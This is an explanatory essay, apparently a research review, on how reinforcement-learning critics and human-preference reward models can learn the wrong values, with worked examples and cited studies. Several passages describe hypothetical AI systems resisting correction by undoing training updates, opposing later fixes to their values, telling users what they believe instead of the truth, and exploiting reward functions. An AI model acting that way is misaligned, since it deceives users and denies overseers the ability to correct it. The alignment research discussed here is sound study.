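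Developers could reduce the mistakes by giving raters AI assistants, an approach called scalable oversight. Fewer mistakes would greatly slow the change but would not reverse the direction of training. If raters' beliefs differed from the truth in only 0.1% of drafts instead of 10%, the honest critic's penalty for falsehood would take about 14,000 updates to fall by half. A penalty on the critic's weights might then stop the change, as it did in the example of the overconfident answers.

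Whether the mistakes are easy to learn is harder to judge. Towards_Keeperhood takes "Do what the human wants" to mean doing what the person would like if they knew all the consequences. That rule is less simple than it sounds. It is more complicated than predicting whether the person will like the text in front of them, and it predicts their rating less well. To warn against intuitions about simplicity, Towards_Keeperhood quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Some biologists before 1966 believed that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding, because groups that did so would avoid running out of food. When Michael J. Wade later selected laboratory groups of insects for low numbers, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. The biologists had expected evolution to find the solution that seemed natural to them. The example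 is a good reason to distrust such expectations about gradient descent, but it doesn't show that agreement is easier to learn than honesty.

#### Whether shared concepts help

One reason for optimism is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that many kinds of mind, human and artificial, will use roughly the same high-level concepts. For example, almost any observer of Earth should form a concept of trees. If honesty and helpfulness are also concepts of this kind, the world model will contain them and the critic can use them easily. Towards_Keeperhood doubts that the hypothesis holds for all human concepts, since love and laughter may be complicated for a system without the brain circuits behind them.

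John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who has worked on the hypothesis, commented that it applies mainly to the world model. A world model has to match the structure of the environment, whereas a critic has to match a reward signal that consists of one number at a time. The critic takes its inputs from the world model's concepts, but this doesn't determine which of them it will value. Another commenter replied that rewards can convey a lot of information over a whole training run, especially when a capable model assigns them by detailed criteria. For example, a million thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings can carry up to a million bits.

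Neither point gives much reason to expect the critic in the example to track honesty. The concept of what the user believes is presumably as natural as the concept of what is true, and richer ratings would also teach the critic more about the rater's mistakes.

#### Habits from human text

The critic in the example starts from scratch, but language models are pretrained first. Byrnes discusses the difference in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. A language model that learns in pretraining which word people write in a given context will then write that word itself. People, however, imitate each other only when they want to. They may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, or avoid it because someone they despise does. A language model therefore picks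 up many human habits, including a good deal of honesty, without being rewarded for them.

How long such habits last depends on the kind of learner. The critic with two penalties has a single best fit, so starting it off honest only delays the change. A policy's starting habits may have permanent effects, because a strategy it never tries can't earn reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model in which the final solution can depend on which strategies the learner happens to explore first. Byrnes nevertheless expects the influence of human text to shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning, and Towards_Keeperhood thinks it might. o3's tendency to follow its grader increased during training, which is consistent with this, though that evidence comes from one training run.

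#### Agents that resist correction

Besides avoiding experiences that would change its values, a capable agent might interfere with its training directly. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes suggests that it might lower its own learning rates, build a successor with different training code, or inspect each update and undo the ones it dislikes. An honest agent could use these methods to stay honest, but only if it became capable of them before training eroded its honesty. If it had already learned to tell users what they believe, it could preserve that habit instead.

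#### Reward or something close to it

Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that the critic will predict reward well, and many different critics could do that. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar point about whole AI systems. Some people predict that powerful AI will pursue reward, others that it will have a mixture of habits tied to particular contexts, and others that it will have an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three are plausible because an AI with any of these motivations could behave in ways that earn high reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that the usual reasons for expecting an AI to seek reward, such as the simplicity of the goal, are also reasons to expect various related goals.

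Training constrains a critic more than a whole system, because it compares the critic's estimates with actual rewards. Still, if the user's approval and the number recording it always agree during training, as with the magic box and the camera, training cannot favour a critic that values the approval over one that values the number. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises that such differences, invisible in training, can lead to radically different results in deployment. Towards_Keeperhood similarly concludes that the critic may come to predict reward "or at least close correlates of reward".

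#### Why variety may matter more than length

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when training would lead a policy to reason about reward. The model divides attempts at a task into those that use such reasoning and those that rely on a local habit. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common, and each improves with practice. Either could eventually earn full reward, so even endless training need not produce reasoning about reward. In the extreme case, the policy could memorise a good action for every training situation.

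Suppose a policy reasons about its grader in 1% of attempts. On a single task, the local habit gets 99 times as much practice and may become perfect before the reasoning spreads. Now suppose there are 100 tasks, and skill at reasoning about graders transfers completely between them, while the habits don't transfer at all. The reasoning then gets about as much practice in total as each habit does. If it also earns more reward at the start, it will probably win on most tasks. The essay therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and that enough variety can compensate for a low starting rate. This could explain why training on many tasks would strengthen thoughts about reward, as Turner suggests.

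The prediction depends on how well each skill carries over, which nobody has measured for this purpose. The model also assumes that getting better at a task by habit does not help a policy that reasons about reward, an assumption the essay calls unrealistic. Byrnes questioned the basic division because he thinks it conflates whether a system plans ahead with whether it treats the reward process as something it could change. An agent could plan carefully to exploit a badly written reward function without considering changing the function.

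### Fitting reward too closely or too loosely

If further training brings a critic closer to reward, developers may not welcome the result. In *Perils*, Byrnes imagines a brain-like AI whose world model and critic both keep learning. The longer the critic learns, the more closely the AI's desires fit the reward function, including any flaws in it.

Silver and Sutton suggested that if a user asked for help with fitness, the reward could be calculated from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. Byrnes replies that a sufficiently capable agent that fitted this reward closely might force the user to exercise forever, drug them to make them sleep, or attach their step counter to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton would also let user feedback adjust how the reward function combines its measurements. Byrnes answers that the agent could then coerce users into giving good feedback, and that choosing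 among many combinations doesn't help if the agent can exploit all of them.

If a critic fits the reward too loosely, its values may depend on which experiences came first, which makes them hard to predict. With a close fit, a developer can at least examine the reward function and ask which strategies would score well. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with *concept extrapolation*, which is how an AI extends its concepts to situations unlike any it has met.

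Suppose an AI values helpfulness and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some meanings of "helpful" and conflict with others. A person would think it over and consult their social instincts. An AI without such instincts might form a preference almost at random, or reject every option and do nothing. It might also replace its old concept with new ones that it doesn't value. Byrnes thinks people underestimate the problem because words like "flourishing" partly mean "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they consult their own sense of what is good, whereas the AI has only the associations it has learned.

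A commenter objected that models such as Claude already reason well about fairly unfamiliar moral questions. The commenter also argued that much of human morality comes from culture and argument, not instinct, since for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even when living alongside slaves. Byrnes admitted that he might have been missing something. He agreed that present language models are basically fine, but attributed this mainly to their imitation of human text. His essay also noted that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so a strange scenario may be more familiar to a language model than it seems. The objection is therefore stronger for language models than for the brain-like AI that Byrnes has in mind.

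Finding the right amount of fitting may not be enough, because, as another commenter pointed out, a critic can predict the ratings badly and still value a falsehood above a truth. For example, after 40 updates from zero, the critic with two penalties values a falsehood that the user believes at about 0.62 and a truth that the user rejects at about 0.45. The ratings are 1 and 0, while a critic that tracked truth would give 0 and 1.

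### Stopping the critic's training

The simplest remedy is to set the critic's learning rate to zero at some point while the world model goes on learning. Machine-learning engineers often stop training early to prevent overfitting. This works when the true pattern is simple, because a network tends to learn it first and fit the noise in the data later. In 2020 Wentworth described a similar hope that an AI would learn a fairly simple concept of human values before it learned the details of how developers had collected their data.

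Byrnes thinks early stopping alone is too crude, because the intended value may not be the simpler one. In the honesty example, a critic that starts from zero assigns a higher value to agreement than to truth from the first update, so there is no good moment to stop. Stopping early would help only a critic that starts out honest, which would stay mostly honest if developers stopped within the first few dozen updates.

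Towards_Keeperhood mentions early stopping as one way to keep a critic from valuing reward itself. Another is to prevent the AI from learning about reward, its own training or the people who rate it. That would be difficult for a chatbot because its world model has to predict what users will say, and it is probably too late for language models that have already been trained on text about all three.

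Stopping the updates may also make the AI less capable, because updating the critic lets an agent store the value of useful steps instead of working it out each time. Byrnes expects that planning could largely replace these stored values, and that developers could allow updates too weak to compete with the values they want to protect. But even a completely frozen critic may not have stable values, because its input comes from a world model that is still changing. If the activity that once represented a happy user comes to represent something else, the same weights will assign a high value to that instead.

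### Setting a value by hand

Developers could instead choose what the critic values, as Seth Herd, who has built computational models of the brain, proposed in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023). They would wait until the AI understood the world well but was still under their control, and then prompt it to think about, for example, helping people get what they want. While it did, they would press a "set value to max" button that strengthened the connections from the active concepts to the critic. Herd acknowledged that developers would still need to find the right concepts inside the network and decide what they really wanted, and that the AI's values might change later.

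Byrnes described a similar proposal in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), using "human flourishing" as the concept. He compares the edited AI to someone whose greatest hero announces that the moon is wonderful, and who might then collect moon-themed cards, volunteer for a lunar mission and oppose anyone who planned to destroy the moon. In Byrnes's simple model, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. If the thought of a moon poster is half "moon" and half things with zero value, raising the value of "moon" from 0 to 10 raises the value of the poster to 5. Similarly, any plan that the AI associated with human flourishing would become more attractive to it.

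Byrnes called the plan mediocre and listed many ways for it to fail:

- Developers might find the wrong concept. If they recorded the AI's activity while someone in a video said "human flourishing", they might pick out the concept of a person saying those words. A concept like "I am being helpful" would be even harder to find, because they would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and pretended help can look the same.
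- If everything except flourishing had a value of zero, the AI would recharge its battery only if it worked out each time how this served flourishing. A practical system would probably need to value useful steps directly, and on reflection it might come to prefer some of them to flourishing.
- Developers would have to make the change after the AI understood the concept but before it was able and willing to resist.
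- The concept might break apart as the AI learned more. It might, for example, stop people from changing themselves with technology because the result no longer seemed human.

He was less worried that the AI would deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because they would judge that plan by their present values. A commenter on the *Plan for mediocre alignment* replied that the same mechanism protects mistaken values. Someone who already believes the paper circle is the moon will judge any correction by that belief and reject it. The commenter compared this to people who say they value harmony in a group but have learned to avoid conflict, which leaves its causes in place. This is a serious problem for the plan, because an AI with a slightly wrong concept of flourishing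 would have a reason to oppose any later correction.

Herd remained more hopeful. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) names Byrnes's plan as one of the two most promising, while warning that it is untested and that plenty could go wrong. Byrnes has become more doubtful. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he writes that the plan seems to clash with an AI that keeps learning and meeting new situations, and that it would produce motivations unlike those of any agent that has ever existed.

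### Letting reward depend on thoughts

Most reward functions depend only on what a system visibly does and what happens as a result. Byrnes calls these *behaviourist*. With such a function, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught, and he expects a capable learner to discover this. He would rather the reward also depended on what the system is thinking, as he believes it does in people. In *Reward Function Design*, he gives the example of someone who realises that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment. The realisation is rewarding at once, although nothing outside the person's head has changed.

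Byrnes explains the mechanism with spiders. Evolution could build a circuit that detects a large spider in view and makes the sight unpleasant, but not one that directly detects a spider the person only knows is nearby. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would learn that closing their eyes solved the problem. Byrnes proposes that another part of the brain learns to predict the first circuit's response and can also trigger it. This predictor also responds to the thought of a spider, so the situation stays unpleasant when the eyes are closed, and the critic keeps learning that it is bad.

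Compassion may work in a similar way. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a series of secret deals. The first would protect 100,000 people from HIV but put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and a later one would destroy a planet of happy aliens to get his spouse a bubble tea. An AI with a behaviourist reward function might learn from many small undetected offences that it can gain from secret harm. Byrnes would refuse the later deal because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant. He suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people while they are present and stops updating this ability when they are absent, but still reacts to thoughts about them. If so, people don't gradually learn to stop caring about anyone they can't see. This pause in learning is selective, so most other desires can still change.

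Selective stopping can also preserve errors. A fear of spiders can survive thousands of harmless encounters because expecting to be afraid makes a person afraid, which seems to confirm the expectation. Human social instincts are also unreliable. A commenter guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would go on accepting the secret deals, and argued that the police and the need to cooperate explain much of people's good behaviour. Byrnes agreed, and said that he uses human kindness only as proof that such motivation is possible. In *My AGI safety research*, he says his main worry about copying these instincts is that they may work well only in agents that think at human speed and live in a society where power is balanced.

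In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes considers an AI that wants people to feel pleasure and also takes pride in following their norms. It might gradually shift the norms until people accepted a life on drugs, without ever breaking the norms of the day. To avoid this, the AI would need to distinguish advice from manipulation, and Byrnes has found no definition that does so reliably. A rule against changing what people want would forbid telling them relevant facts, because those can change what they want. An AI that didn't care what people concluded would be bad at explaining difficult ideas. Byrnes suspects that the ordinary distinction depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's choices have no earlier causes, and that an AI would rely on it less as it became better at predicting people.

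Wentworth thinks a usable definition probably exists. He argues that a general intelligence has to divide problems into parts, and that the processes working on different parts must not take over one another's goals. Any capable AI would therefore need some internal rule against manipulation, which might also apply to its dealings with people. Byrnes replied that human brains don't have separate processes of this kind. For example, someone drying a sweater before going out still has in mind that they want to look nice, so they don't shrink the sweater in a hot dryer. Wentworth answered that people often do lose sight of the larger aim. He admits that his argument doesn't specify the rule, so developers can't yet put it into a reward function.

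## Learning rewards from people who judge by value

Developers often train reward models on people's choices, but a person may choose something because they like it or because of what they expect it to lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. If Alice enjoys vegetables, her choice reflects reward, and the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, her choice reflects value, the future reward she expects, and the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

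The usual training method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour, called segments, and asks which they prefer. It assumes that they compare the *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards within each segment:

P(segment 1 preferred) = σ(sum of rewards in segment 1 − sum of rewards in segment 2)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 4 into about 98%. The algorithm adjusts the learned reward function until these probabilities fit people's choices. Marklund and Van Roy object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) that people also consider what will happen after the segment ends. Someone who cares only about winning at chess will usually prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, and the algorithm may learn to reward capturing queens for its own sake. A reward model trained this way can end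 up containing a value estimate, even though it isn't meant to be a critic.

### An agent that never leaves the means

Marklund and colleagues show how much harm this can do in a world with three states:

- The *common state* gives a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε at each step and otherwise stays where it is.
- The *instrumental goal* is a means and gives a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
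- The *terminal goal* is what the person wants for its own sake and gives a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state whatever it does.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. An agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. The general formula is

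average reward = ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε)

An agent that stays in the common state averages 0, and one that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there averages −1, the worst possible result.

The instrumental goal nevertheless has a high value, because an agent there can reach the terminal goal in one step without the long wait. With the best policy, starting there instead of in the common state is worth about 97 in extra reward. A learned reward function that consists of 95% true reward and 5% value would give these scores:

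| | Common state | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value, relative to the common state | 0 | 97.06 | 99.03 |
| Mixture with 5% value | 0 | 3.90 | 99.95 |

The terminal goal still scores far higher than the instrumental goal in the mixture. But an agent gets 3.90 per step by staying at the instrumental goal, and an average of only 1.02 by always moving on. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore stay at the instrumental goal forever, losing 1 unit of true reward per step. With these numbers, the best policy changes once value makes up about 2% of the mixture. If M were much larger, about 1% would be enough.

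Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state world. They say that a learned reward function r̂ *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, after rescaling r̂ by a positive factor and adding a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where r is the true reward and V is the value under the best policy. Suppose that β never falls below some fixed positive number, however small. Then, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the average learned reward has a true average of −1. Their proof uses an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β², which for a β of 5% means an M above 3,600. The example with an M of 100 shows that the failure can occur under much milder conditions.

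#### How value gets into the learned reward

Marklund and colleagues argue that common reward learning methods don't separate means from ends. Their argument uses Marklund and Van Roy's earlier model of choice, in which people compare segments by their *bootstrapped return*. This is the partial return plus the value of the state in which the segment ends.

When a person compares two single steps from the same state, the reward of that state cancels out, so the choice depends only on the values of the two states the steps lead to. The algorithm models the choice as depending on the rewards of those two states, so it learns their values as if they were rewards. With unlimited data, a chain of such comparisons linking all the states, and a learned function that can take any form, r̂ equals V plus a constant. In the three-state world, using this r̂ as the reward keeps the agent at the instrumental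 goal whenever M is above about 1.01 (for an ε of 0.01). With longer segments, the algorithm learns a mix of reward and value.

The theorems about harm cover only this one small world. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever very rewarding states are hard to revisit and it is easy to stay in some state with high value but low reward. They acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

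One of their cases comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. It could keep collecting that reward by staying, but could complete the level only once. In another of their cases, a hypothetical AI rewarded for taking steps towards its own shutdown might stay on so that it could keep taking them.

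### If people judge by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a different account, in which people judge how far a segment falls short of the best available behaviour. For one action, this shortfall is the negative of the *optimal advantage*:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible, and V\*(s) is the expected return from acting as well as possible throughout. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. The *regret* of a segment is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, so the regret model is

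P(segment 1 preferred) = σ(regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1)

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. One segment shows two steps towards the goal and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that choices will split evenly. Each step away is wasted and takes another step to undo, so the second segment has a regret of 4, and the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first. The partial-return model also predicts that people will favour a segment in which a car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it over one in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape.

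To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points, hitting a sheep cost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a point or two. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They then measured how well each model, given the true rewards, predicted these choices:

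| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The small difference in loss understates the evidence that people consider value. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects improved more. People had just learned the rewards of this simple game, so their choices are weak evidence of how they judge more complicated behaviour.

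#### Mistaking advantage for reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox and colleagues asked what happens if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The regret model has the same form as the partial return model, except that it adds up advantages instead of rewards, so the algorithm learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function and treats it as the reward function.

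If the approximation is exact, the mistake is harmless. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so no policy can collect a total above 0, and a policy collects exactly 0 only by always choosing a best action. The same policies are therefore best for both the advantage function and the true reward. Training can even be faster, because each action's score already accounts for its later consequences. In 100 small grid worlds, an agent learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward.

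Errors in the learned function can make the mistake harmful, especially in tasks that end. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted choice between two segments of equal length, so people's choices don't determine that constant. Suppose the robot that gets a reward of −1 for each step can also walk into a wall and stay where it is, which has an advantage of −1. If the algorithm learns scores that are all 1.5 too high, walking into the wall earns 0.5 every time, and the robot can collect more by doing this forever than by reaching its goal. The same danger arises whenever a path that returns to its starting state has a positive total score.

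Knox and colleagues compared two uses of the learned function in 1,080 training runs with simulated preferences. One agent treated it as a reward and planned ahead, while the other took the action with the highest score. The two performed equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task ought to end. They reduced the problem by adding segments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each extra step. This brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0.

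#### Why chatbots may avoid the problem

*Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference* (Knox, 2023) suggests that this explains why the usual method works so well for chatbots. Developers typically train a chatbot to give the reply that the reward model scores highest, without adding up scores over the rest of the conversation. If the scores are rewards, this amounts to setting the discount factor to 0 and ignoring everything that happens after the reply. If they are advantages, choosing the highest score is correct, because an advantage already includes later consequences. Knox presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and the supporting human data come from the delivery game, not from people rating text.

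The explanation would no longer apply if developers added up the scores over a long interaction. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on a reward learned from choices between transcripts of professional therapy. In treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer, perhaps starting with a minute. If the learned reward is high for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI can collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever than by curing the patient.

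### Why confusing value with reward is worse

The three-state world shows why one study finds severe harm and the other finds that the mistake often does little damage. These are the average scores per step, with ε at 0.01 and M at 100, if the agent's reward is the exact value or the exact advantage:

| Policy | True reward | Value used as reward | Advantage used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | −0.97 |
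| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.92 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | −1.97 |

Value stays high while the agent remains in a promising state. Advantage compares each action with the best one available, so an agent that stays at the instrumental goal loses 1.97 at every step. In every row, the advantage score is the true average minus 0.97, so the policies keep their correct order.

This difference also appears with hand-written rewards. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for steering a simulated bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal. In 1999 Ng and colleagues showed how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. Their method adds reward when the agent's prospects improve and subtracts the same amount when they get worse, so riding in a circle gains nothing. Using the optimal advantage as the reward is equivalent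 to applying their method with V\* as the measure of prospects.

The two accounts of human judgement are closer than the results suggest. In a world without chance, the regret of a segment is

V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

The part in brackets is the bootstrapped return. If two segments begin in the same state and people judge value correctly, V\*(start) cancels out and both accounts predict the same choices. The result then depends on whether the algorithm scores states or actions. Marklund and colleagues assume that it gives rewards to states, so it can fit a person's preference for a step only by giving a high reward to the state where the step ends. Knox and colleagues let it score actions, so it can give the high score to the action instead. Even then, comparisons between segments that share a starting state don't determine how scores in one state compare with scores in another,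 so the scores around some loop might still add up to a positive total.

If segments begin in different states, the two accounts can also predict different human preferences. Suppose one segment shows a van standing still next to its destination, and another shows a van driving efficiently towards it from far away. A person who judges by bootstrapped return may prefer the first because that van is closer, while a person who judges by regret will prefer the second because that van wasted nothing. The delivery-game data support the idea that value has some influence on people's preferences, but Knox and colleagues did not compare regret with bootstrapped return in their main test.

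#### When people are wrong about the world

Both value and advantage depend on what a person believes will happen next. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot near the left edge of a grid, with treasure on the right. Someone who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right will approve of moving left. In fact, the edge is solid. An algorithm that assumes the person knows this will infer that moving left at the edge is rewarding in itself. The robot may then keep pushing against the edge.

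They worked out whether an algorithm with unlimited data would be sure to learn a reward function that matches the person's goals:

| How people choose | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
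| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The reassuring result about advantage therefore holds only if people know how the world works and what the best behaviour would be. That is a strong assumption for tasks where people want an AI's help because they don't know what to do.

Marklund and Van Roy propose learning two functions from people's choices, one for reward and one for value. A false belief about the edge of the grid then affects only the value function, and developers can train the agent on the reward function alone. On a 5 by 5 grid, two simulated people had the same goal, but one believed the robot could pass through the edges. The method recovered the shared goal from either person's choices, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. It needed fewer comparisons when both segments ended in the same state, because the value of that state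 cancels out, so any preference has to come from what happened on the way.

The method works only if people choose roughly by bootstrapped return, and its test used simulated people designed to choose that way. It may also demand too much of real people. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, expects complex tasks to need many choices between long segments, and suggests that an AI could make each choice and give a brief reason, which a person would accept or reject.

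### Changing how people give preferences

Developers could also try to make people's choices fit the preference model that the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this with versions of the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tried to change only how people turned what they wanted into a choice.

Showing people each segment's partial return or regret moved their choices clearly towards whichever number they saw. This is only a proof of concept, because calculating either number requires the true reward function. Training people to calculate one of the numbers themselves also clearly affected how they judged segments from the same game. When people trained on the delivery game then judged a different game with a spaceship, training in partial return still had an effect, but training in regret did not. The researchers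 suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. The untrained group's choices in the spaceship game were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

The easiest change to make was to the wording of the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly but reliably towards partial return. Asking which path showed better decision-making had no reliable effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, asking which path people would prefer to start with was meant to make them consider the expected outcome, including luck, but the only reliable shift was towards regret, which ignores luck. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, so small effects would have been easy to miss.

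Asking about immediate outcomes directs people's attention to reward, which could help them separate means from ends, but closer agreement with the algorithm's assumption did not always produce a better reward function. People trained to judge by partial return did so more consistently, yet the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that partial-return judgements leave out, such as the constant that determines whether an agent should finish its task.

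Judgements of outcomes can also leave out whether a risk is worth taking. In an example from Knox and colleagues' 2022 study, an agent can decline a gamble and get 0, or accept it for an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. People who always prefer the better outcome will rank winning above declining and declining above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. People who judge the decision will show whether the gamble was worth taking, but will rate accepting it the same whether the agent wins or loses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore suggest collecting both kinds of judgement, so that an algorithm can learn from each what the other leaves out.

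## Which human quantity an AI should learn

Marklund and Van Roy's method of training an agent on a person's rewards alone makes sense when the person simply wants a robot to reach some treasure. It makes less sense when the rewards are signals in a human brain, because people often refuse things that would produce a great deal of reward. An AI that is meant to serve someone could aim at any of three things:

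- *Brain reward* is the signal that a person's largely inborn circuits produce in response to what happens to them, such as a sweet taste or a burn. It corresponds to an artificial learner's reward function.
- *Learned estimates* are how good or bad the person now expects things to be, given their history. They correspond to the critic.
- *Reflective endorsement* is what the person would approve of if they knew the consequences, had time to think and could question their own reactions. An ordinary actor-critic system has nothing that corresponds to this.

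For a favourite breakfast, all three will probably agree. In these four cases they may not:

| | Brain reward | Learned estimates | Reflective endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin, never tried | Very high for some people, unpleasant for others | Usually very low | Usually against |
| Heroin, after addiction | Often high, though pleasure can lag behind craving | High | Often against |
| An unfamiliar food | Unknown until the person tastes it | A guess from similar foods | Usually in favour of trying a little |
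| Becoming a parent | Changes once the child arrives | A guess that may later reverse | May differ before and after |

### Human preferences as a critic's outputs

Seth Herd's *Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes setting an AI's values by hand, and also suggests that "values" may mean nearly the same thing in people as in reinforcement learning, namely an estimate of discounted future reward. On this account, when someone values freedom, their concept of freedom triggers a dopamine response, much as a cue for food does in a rat. People can value more things than rats can because they have more abstract concepts. The same system would give value to small subgoals, such as writing one function of a program, which would help people work for a long time without material reward.

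Recordings from animals provide the firmest evidence. If food follows a cue only half the time, the cue and the food, when it comes, each produce about half their usual dopamine response. Brain scans of people show activity consistent with dopamine release when they receive money or social approval. Monkeys' dopamine neurons also respond when the animal is about to learn how much water it will get, even though knowing this doesn't change the amount. Information isn't food or drink, so this result somewhat supports the idea that the dopamine system can value abstract things.

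Herd admits that the precise evidence mostly concerns animals predicting simple rewards a few seconds ahead. Nobody has comparable data on abstract ideas, so applying these findings on rewards such as food to ideas such as freedom is an extrapolation. The human results fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit a theory in which the critic accounts for only some preferences.

Another problem is that if the thought of freedom is rewarding in itself, a person could spend all day imagining it instead of acting. Herd answered that the brain can learn to tell daydreams from plans. Someone who spends the afternoon imagining fresh meat will be hungry in the evening, which should lower their estimate of the value of daydreaming. A commenter doubted that this would be enough, because any flaw in such a flexible critic could quickly get out of control. The commenter preferred the psychologist Michael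 Tomasello's idea that inborn social motives drive most of what people do. Herd thought an inborn reward for approval probably exists but had found no hard evidence for it. If the commenter is right, the critic can value fewer things than Herd supposes, but people's preferences could still be largely its outputs.

### Why reward circuits are not enough

Another commenter objected that heroin would strongly excite their reward system, yet it would be wrong to say they prefer heroin. People's plans and actions depend on what they have learned from the rewards they have actually received, and for most people that learning generalises to avoiding heroin. If an AI were given a person's reward circuits, separated from the rest of the brain, it could discover that heroin would be rewarding but not that the person doesn't want it, because that preference comes from what the person has learned over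 their life.

The commenter also gave an evolutionary reason to expect this. Evolution could not build in a complete picture of how to live, so it rewarded small steps that tended to lead our ancestors towards useful habits. People were never meant to value those rewards for their own sake. For example, a liking for sweetness may have led people to ripe fruit, but an AI that took sweetness as the goal would give them syrup instead.

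The disagreement with Herd was partly about terminology, because the commenter used "critic" for the circuits that produce reward. If the critic is instead the learned part, as in an artificial system, the objection is very strong against brain reward but weak against learned estimates, which also depend on a person's history. Herd similarly replied that people who avoid heroin picture a life of stealing and withdrawal, like the characters' in *Trainspotting*, and that their critic gives that picture a very low value.

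Herd described such a decision as a rough sum over whatever consequences come to mind. Suppose a person's critic values the rush from heroin at 50 and the life that follows at −200. The total is 50 if they think only of the rush and −150 if they think of both. This person would answer very differently if an AI asked whether they would enjoy a few hours of bliss than if it asked whether they wanted to take heroin. The AI would need to know which consequences people have in mind when they choose, as well as what they choose.

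#### Actor or critic

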